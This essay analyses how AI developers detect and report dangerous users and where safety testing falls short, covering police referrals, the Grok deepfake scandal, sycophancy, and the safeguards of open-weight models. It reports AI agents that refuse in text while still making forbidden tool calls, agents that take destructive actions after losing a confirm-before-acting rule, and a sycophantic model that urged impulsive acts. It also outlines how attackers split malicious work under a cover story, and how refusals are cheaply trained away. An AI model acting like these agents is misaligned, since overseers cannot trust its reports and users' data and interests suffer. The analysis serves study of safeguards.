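In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". Staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

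On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at a school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded a ban from ChatGPT by using a second account. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who come back, but it discovered the second account only after the police announced her name, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported.

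O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI can now consider the risk of an attack imminent even if the user has not discussed its target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders.

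OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, so some of the changes probably came before the attack. A developer that lowers its threshold could also apply the new criteria to accounts it has recently banned for violence, but O'Leary did not promise to do that.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of a seriously injured girl has sued the company for negligence.

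In September, the province also sued, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have prevented it, but nobody can know. The police had already had several mental health contacts with the shooter, and a report in June 2025 would have reached them eight months before the attack. They might have searched the house, or they might only have added the report to their records.

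It is also hard to judge whether OpenAI's reviewers made a reasonable decision despite the terrible outcome, because that depends on what the shooter wrote. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The old threshold looks wrong for this kind of case, though, because a plan can be credible for months before it is imminent. A ban also protects the service more than it protects possible victims, since the person still has the plan and the developer can no longer see what they write.

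### When should a developer call the police?

A developer may be the only one who has seen a user's plan, and police can find out things that a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a gun. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded the places she often visited and described waiting for her in a gym's car park. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

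He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said he owned no guns. If that is true, even a user dangerous enough to convict had made up part of what he typed, and reviewers must decide from such text alone.

The base rate is also much lower for murder than for most violations. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 million conversations come from people who will really try to kill someone. The same two checks would flag about nine of them, along with roughly 1,000 false alarms. If the developer referred everyone flagged to the police, more than 99% of them would be innocent. Human reviewers can rule out some of the false alarms, but to do so they have to predict what a stranger will do.

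Mistakes can be serious. In Brazil, the authorities held a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. They accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, his lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Whether or not he is innocent, the complaint is fair, because a violent message can mean something different if the chatbot has just proposed a scene for a thriller.

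Anthropic's reviewers face the same decisions. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The account comes from an arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

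Some people want the law to require companies to report users. Marple, who runs the AI risk nonprofit Maiden Labs, told The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that chatbot companies should file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve a crime. Banks send theirs to a regulator. One advantage of a similar system is that a specialist office could discard weak reports about chatbot users before police visited a teenager's home.

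Yahoo's security chief objected in the same article that such a duty could turn companies into agents of the government. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but mostly doesn't restrict private companies. If the law made a company search its users' chats for the police, a court might treat the search as a government search, and the investigations companies now carry out voluntarily could become unlawful. Mike German, a former FBI agent, added that the police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

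The broader objection is about privacy. People confide in chatbots about rage, abuse and suicidal thoughts, and some will stop if they think the police might read what they write. Those who stop may include the people who most need to hear about a crisis line. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that holding companies liable for failing to report would encourage them to monitor everyone more closely.

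OpenAI gave a related reason for its caution before Tumbler Ridge, saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people if police arrived unannounced. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy takes that concern seriously and also argues against relying on referrals because they happen only when harm is already close, whereas safer design could prevent some cases from getting that far.

Companies have options short of calling the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults, who can name a trusted contact. But when Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested newly created teen accounts, parents got no alerts about conversations on suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the testing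 may have ended before the parental controls were fully active.

On balance, OpenAI was right to stop requiring that users spell out a target, means and date before it refers them. But a developer that faces lawsuits whenever it misses a killer, and no penalty when it makes a false report, will tend to refer too many people. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, makes this argument about the fines in that Canadian bill. American law is also unsettled. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union says she expects more lawsuits over what companies must report.

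### What the published numbers can show

From July to September 2026, OpenAI alerted the police or other authorities to possible violence more than 200 times, and it says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many users or conversations it drew them from. It also gave no figure for earlier quarters. If the total rises next quarter, the cause could be more violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

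OpenAI reports child abuse far more often than threats of violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise a known one, whereas a threat may never be carried out. The gap therefore does not mean that OpenAI takes violence less seriously.

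In the same six months, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. Governments initiated these requests, so the counts don't measure how well OpenAI finds dangerous users on its own.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals that the police considered credible, the number that turned out to be mistaken, and the number of attackers whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported. OpenAI would need the police to tell it what happened to each referral.

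Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a rate of violations instead of a count. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations. Chance strongly affects a number that small, so the true rate could easily be a third as high or more than twice as high, which is a range of about 650 to 4,700 violations per 100 million conversations.

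Labelling errors also matter. If the analysis labelled one in 100,000 innocent conversations as a violation, two or three of the five would be mistakes. It could also miss a propagandist who asks for 30 cheerful posts about a candidate without mentioning that they will appear under 30 false names.

The week may not have been typical either. About 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app concerned elections or voting at that point, but the share passed 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic concluded afterwards that misuse had remained rare. That is probably true as a share of conversations, but one conversation can produce the text for a thousand fake accounts, so a low share is weak evidence that the harm was small.

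## Which harms slip between testing and rules?

Some harms get past both testing and usage policies because a developer forbids a use without testing whether the model helps with it. Others do so because testers evaluate the model's text when the damage comes from its actions. Harms are hardest to catch when the user breaks no rule and each answer looks acceptable on its own.

### Forbidden but rarely tested

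Developers forbid far more kinds of harm than public benchmarks test. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three leading safety benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories of AIR 2024, the hierarchy of risks taken from company and government policies. SALAD-Bench, which combined eight older benchmarks, covered 32 of the categories, HEx-PHI covered 23, and HarmBench covered 12. Of the 45 categories, 21 had tests in at most one of the three benchmarks. All three omitted automated decisions about people, efforts to deter people from taking part in democracy, and non-consensual nudity.

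A developer may test privately for a risk that no public benchmark covers. But customers then can't compare its model with others on that risk, and the developer gets no public credit for improving.

The researchers wrote 5,694 prompts to fill the gaps and ran them on 22 models. Average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%. Automated decisions were among the weakest areas. When a prompt included someone's financial details, most models decided whether the person qualified for credit, without warning against using the answer to make a real decision.

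It is debatable whether a model fails when it helps with a loan application. Anthropic's usage policy lets lenders use Claude for this if a qualified person reviews the result, so a model that always refused would be no use to lenders who follow the rules. No prompt can test whether that reviewer exists. Tests can in principle check whether a model helps with a banned use, but they mostly can't check whether a customer meets the conditions for using its answers.

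Those models are now outdated, but later work has also found uneven results. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten safety policies, partly based on developers' published rules, and generated 25 hostile prompts for each. On average, the 20 models gave safe answers to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation but only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation.

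Contreras helped develop the commercial tool that wrote the prompts and scored the answers. The prompts may also differ in difficulty. Some misinformation examples ask about the flat Earth or a staged moon landing, which a model can handle without much judgement. The 71-point difference is therefore a poor measure of how much better the models are in one area than the other, but a score of 24.3% is low enough to justify a closer look.

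Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that the number of risk categories a benchmark covers often overstates how deeply it tests them. The benchmarks also focus more on outside pressure, such as malicious users and hidden instructions, than on risks that arise within the agent.

### Grok and a ban with no effective safeguard

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In late 2025, however, users of the social network X discovered that they could give xAI's chatbot Grok a photo of a real person and have it remove the clothes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes children undressed, put in sexual positions and sometimes shown suffering physical harm.

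Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than a minimum, though the harm would still be disastrous if the true number were several times lower.

X initially stressed punishment, warning in early January 2026 that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Closing an account may deter the next offender, but by then the picture exists and others may have copied it.

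A tester could have found this failure in a minute by uploading a photo and typing the request. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its own service, but Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

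Vergnolle argues that the company put speed, edginess and market value first, and so removed Grok's safeguards or never built them. Outsiders can't easily prove that motive, but sexual misuse was easy to foresee because the company had marketed a "spicy" mode for Grok's video generator.

xAI announced technical restrictions in January. In June, dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which relayed an investigation by Wired. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

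Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. It then announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts and devices. The Act applies to X because users share content there. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that it has limited legal power over a standalone chatbot, even one that can make the same images.

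In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but X fixed that problem, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), X could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding.

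The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the existing ones. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) object that the EU's existing rules apply only after the harm and depend on victims to find and report the images. They also found no fixed deadline for removal in those rules, whereas the United States and the UK now require platforms to act within 48 hours.

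A safer Grok would have prevented a great many of these images, but Shultz and colleagues found most of the harm on small, often offshore websites, where the rules for the largest platforms don't apply.

### Thousands of questions, few about the worst risks

A risk can also be overlooked among tests of other things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models lists as sources of serious risk. They first checked the sorting model against 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand.

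| What the question could reveal | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| A tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to attack computer systems | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to do AI research | 0 |

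On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up. The average weights small and large benchmarks equally, and a question can count in more than one category.

Even the well-covered categories are tested less thoroughly than they appear to be. Most of the questions on making things up come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a fabrication. But a model that picks the wrong date for a treaty may not know the right one. TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke false statements, contributed fewer than 800 questions.

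The zeros partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers picked. A general knowledge exam isn't designed to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. They chose benchmarks that developers commonly cite, plus one newer exam, and left out private testing, including work by specialist outside evaluators. By 2026, OpenAI was publishing detailed results on hacking and on whether its models respect boundaries, so the zeros don't show that nobody tests for these dangers.

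The study shows that the results easiest to compare across developers are about the least dangerous problems. A company could report excellent scores on 100,000 questions without reporting anything about loss of control. Prandi and colleagues also point out that the public can't hold a developer to the result of a confidential test.

### When nobody breaks a rule

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and made it much too agreeable. The model flattered people, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

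OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well on the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

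More of the same testing would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because people enjoy flattery. The usage policy didn't help either, since it doesn't forbid users to ask whether they should quit their jobs to pursue a doubtful business idea. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its other results look good.

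Emotional dependence is harder to test for because it can take months to develop. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents more than a million people. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the distress, since lonely and suicidal people may seek it out. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

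The best-known lawsuit on the subject concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself on 11 April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent and rushed its safety testing.

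In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also relied on its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures. OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

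The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. When OpenAI filed its answer, no court had ruled on either side's account or on whether the terms protect the company. Plaintiffs had filed seven more lawsuits with related claims in California courts earlier that month.

Whatever their value in court, the terms are a weak safeguard for someone in Adam's position. The threat of losing an account may deter a fraudster, but it means very little to a person who is thinking of ending his life. A rule against self-harm can still be useful if it prompts the developer to step in. If the figure of 377 flagged messages is right, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger many times, but the company did not respond effectively.

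The case also shows a weakness in how developers test. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A tester who sends one desperate message and gets back a crisis line number will record a success, but the same model might respond differently after several months of conversation.

OpenAI released the April update two weeks after Adam died, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His parents blame the design of the earlier version, so withdrawing the update did not resolve their complaint.

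### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most refusal tests were designed for chatbots, which only produce text. An agent can also make tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as to search a database or send a file. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in words also refrains from carrying it out.

In one scenario, a model working for a drug company gets a request for confidential patient data. It replies that it must follow data protection rules, but in the same interaction it queries the patient database and exports a document.

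Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated tools in six fields: medicines, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user sought forbidden information, some with jailbreaks. The researchers varied how directly the user asked, and ran every scenario with three types of instructions: neutral, stressing safety and encouraging tool use. They analysed 17,420 runs, including harmless requests for comparison. They counted a "gap" whenever the model refused in its final text and revealed no personal data there, but had attempted at least one forbidden tool call.

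| Model | Attempted a forbidden call, neutral instructions | Attempted a forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused in text but attempted one, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 4% |

Even with the safety instructions, there were 219 gaps in about 4,500 runs, or roughly 5%. The share of refusals that were unreliable could be much higher. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, it refused in text 266 times but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. Someone who read only the text would have counted all 266 responses as safe, when only 55 were.

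Claude's lead is also smaller than it looks. Under neutral instructions, it used no tools in 74% of runs, so it could not have made a forbidden call. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided the forbidden tools only 11% to 24% of the time.

Some of the gaps may be less serious than they appear. The researchers judged the text of the final answer, after the tool calls had finished, so a model could have opened a file, seen what it contained and then refused to pass it on. In most fields, they also counted any call to a sensitive data tool as a violation. By that standard, 3.8% of harmless requests also led to violations, and 14.2% did for DeepSeek. But an agent that opens a patient's file and then declines to discuss it may already have breached the patient's privacy.

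The models' reasoning suggests why better refusals may not be enough. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security, but then tried to read four secret passwords and keys anyway. It reasoned that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The researchers' software blocked the attempt. Permissions could go unchecked if a business relies on the model for security and the model assumes the business has its own controls.

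Blocking software did not detectably reduce the number of forbidden calls the models attempted. But under neutral instructions, it reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call put personal data in the answer, by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM. This supports Baracaldo's argument for fixed limits on what an agent can access.

Developers have released stronger models since the researchers ran these tests in February 2026, so the percentages are already dated. The method should stay useful for longer. The whole experiment cost about $120 in fees to the models' providers, so developers can afford to test more than what an agent says.

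An agent can also lose a safety rule partway through a job. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software running the model may replace the earlier part with a summary. Li and colleagues describe cases in which the summary dropped an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then took destructive actions. Nobody had attacked the agent, and a short test would have ended before the software made the summary.

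### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Someone who wants help with a forbidden project can divide it into tasks that each look harmless. Most safeguards check one request or conversation at a time, so every task may get through.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes worked for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke the operation into small tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

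Claude failed to refuse these tasks because each one resembled ordinary security work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them. Monitoring caught the group, but only after some of the break-ins. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much the attackers gained from splitting up the work and how much from their cover story.

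Requests can be much more revealing together than separately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as other users do. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker to only about one in 50,000, so no sensible filter would block it. But if the account makes 20 independent requests of this kind, the odds double with each one and rise about a millionfold in total, making the account roughly ten times more likely to belong to an attacker than to anyone else.

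If the attacker spreads the same 20 requests evenly over four accounts, the odds for each account double only five times, to about one in 3,000. A developer that can link the accounts can still assess all 20 requests together. But if the attacker uses models from four companies, no company has all the requests, and each may have correctly judged its own share to be unremarkable.

The same problem occurs by accident inside businesses. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a marketing campaign. It reads an internal pricing document, drafts an email and sends the draft to an outside marketing platform. Sending a draft is routine, but this one contains confidential prices.

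The researchers built 100 pairs of workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but it breaks company policy in only one of them. A checker that looked only at the final action caught 9% of the violations, while one that reconstructed the whole workflow caught 96%. The 9% figure is low by design, because the researchers chose violations that no single action would reveal.

Their four-week audit of a real company's marketing agent is more informative. By conventional measures the agent looked safe, with policy violations in only 8% of outcomes. When the researchers included the earlier steps, they found unresolved policy risks in 61% of the workflows. Many of these risks had not yet caused harm. For example, a draft with confidential prices does no damage until it leaves the company. The check took less than half a second for a typical action and cost about a quarter of a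 cent.

A business can run such a check because it controls the whole workflow. Deliberate misuse is harder for a developer to catch because the attacker decides where each piece goes. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but that would include information about many innocent customers.

### Harms that build up slowly

Discrimination can be invisible in any single decision. Suppose a bank uses a model to help assess 10,000 loan applicants from each of two ethnic groups with the same range of incomes and debts. The bank approves 62% of the first group and 58% of the second. The second group gets 400 fewer loans, but every rejection letter gives a plausible reason, such as a short credit history.

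Anthropic and OpenAI both require human review for decisions like these, but a reviewer could easily miss the problem. The reviewer sees one application at a time, and a pattern of four in every hundred appears only when someone compares thousands. That comparison also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, which the developer doesn't know and the bank may not record.

Testing before release helps only if the test reflects the bank's customers. Prandi and colleagues found that 96.4% of the bias questions in their collection came from a single benchmark, BBQ. BBQ is a careful test, but it covers only nine characteristics, from a mainly Western point of view. A model could do well on it and still treat applicants unfairly because of their caste or a combination of characteristics, such as age and disability.

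Sexual deepfakes can do similar gradual damage to politics. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" includes pages that advertise an undressing app beside a politician's portrait and search results for material that may never have existed. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women.

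Each image harms the woman in it, though she can at least ask a website to remove it. Some women may also decide not to stand for election because they have seen what happens to those who do. A developer's counts of blocked images and closed accounts would not show how many candidates were lost this way. Finding out would require studying who stands for office over several elections, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from the other reasons people stay out of politics.

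## What remains when anyone can download the model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its output, gives up nearly all enforcement after release. An open-weight model runs on other people's computers, so the developer can't read the requests, close an account or fix a copy someone has already downloaded. The developer's precautions before release still matter, and so does the licence, at least in theory.

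| Safeguard | What happens to it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Removal of dangerous training data | It works until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Trained refusals | The copy has them, but its user can train them away |
| Classifiers | They work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Account monitoring and bans | They disappear, unless a hosting company has its own |
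| Later corrections | They reach only the people who install the new version |
| Usage rules | They survive in the licence |

Training refusals away is cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. Attackers often don't need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI has had similar experiences with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again.

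Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who runs the weights on their own servers can leave both out and has only the trained refusals to get past.

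### Who obeys a licence?

Many open-weight models come with a licence that forbids particular uses, and the same rules can end up covering many other models. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the licence Meta wrote for Llama 2.

Licences mostly restrain firms with something to lose. A bank will ask its lawyers to read the licence before it builds on a model, because a breach could end in a lawsuit, but a fraudster won't. Licences are therefore more useful against careless uses by firms, such as rejecting tenants automatically without anyone checking the decisions, than against crimes such as sending fake invoices.

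Even an obvious breach of a model's terms can be hard to act on. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised. The researchers had described the tool in a published paper, but Meta had no account to close.

The law may not help much either. These licences rely on copyright, which makes it illegal to copy a work without permission. But Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright largely doesn't protect model weights. If they are right, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy the weights. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

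Henderson and Lemley also found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. Developers had suspended some accounts, but that doesn't stop anyone from using a downloaded copy. No later lawsuit over a harmful use of a downloaded model appears to be public, so the courts have yet to settle the question.

Developers keep writing these licences anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot AI attached a restrictive one to its Kimi K3 model in 2026, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The usual definition of open source, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists point by point, rules out discrimination against any field of work, so a model whose licence bans something like weapons work doesn't qualify.

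### Testing the model an attacker could make

A refusal test of the published model has little value if users can remove the refusals. The developer needs to test the most dangerous version that a hostile user could make by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Toh and Jain call this "the test that matters for any open-weight release".

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version on biology tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

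Both versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. At most, gpt-oss slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, and OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most criminals. But the test's conclusion depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, and it covers only two kinds of harm.

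The result also dates from 2025, while the weights will be available indefinitely. An attacker in 2027 can fine-tune the same model with better methods and connect it to better tools. If someone finds a way to get more capability out of the model, its developer can't respond by adding a filter, as it could within a week for a closed model. A developer that publishes weights should therefore want a wider margin below the threshold before release.

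### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Teaching a model knowledge that was left out of its training data is harder than removing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text relevant to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could undo part of the protection.

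Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in a similar way with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the model would not push the limits of what is freely available, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

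| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 47.7 points with the cuts and would have raised it by 57.2 without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

One likely reason is that hacking and programming overlap so much. A model that learns to find and repair a fault in a large program has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more training, including practice in hundreds of fields, so the cuts also came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned. Filtering may work better in biology, where a dangerous project can depend on particular facts that ordinary biology texts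 don't contain.

How much the missing 9.5 points matter depends on the attack. If each flaw is a separate chance to break in, an attacker would need to try 1.2 flaws on average instead of 1.1, which is hardly an obstacle. If the model must succeed at all ten steps of an attack, the chance of success falls from 37% to 12%.

Tests of longer attacks suggest that the released model is still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

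A hostile user could also train Kimi on the missing material. The 90.5% score is a rough guide to how much ability this training might restore, although training such a large model would be expensive.

Moonshot was still right to make the cuts, because they seem to have barely reduced the model's performance. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a percentage point of Claude Opus 5.5. But the cuts are weak evidence that the release was safe.

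### How long do limits on closed models last?

Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone can get similar abilities without the closed model's safeguards. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

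The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

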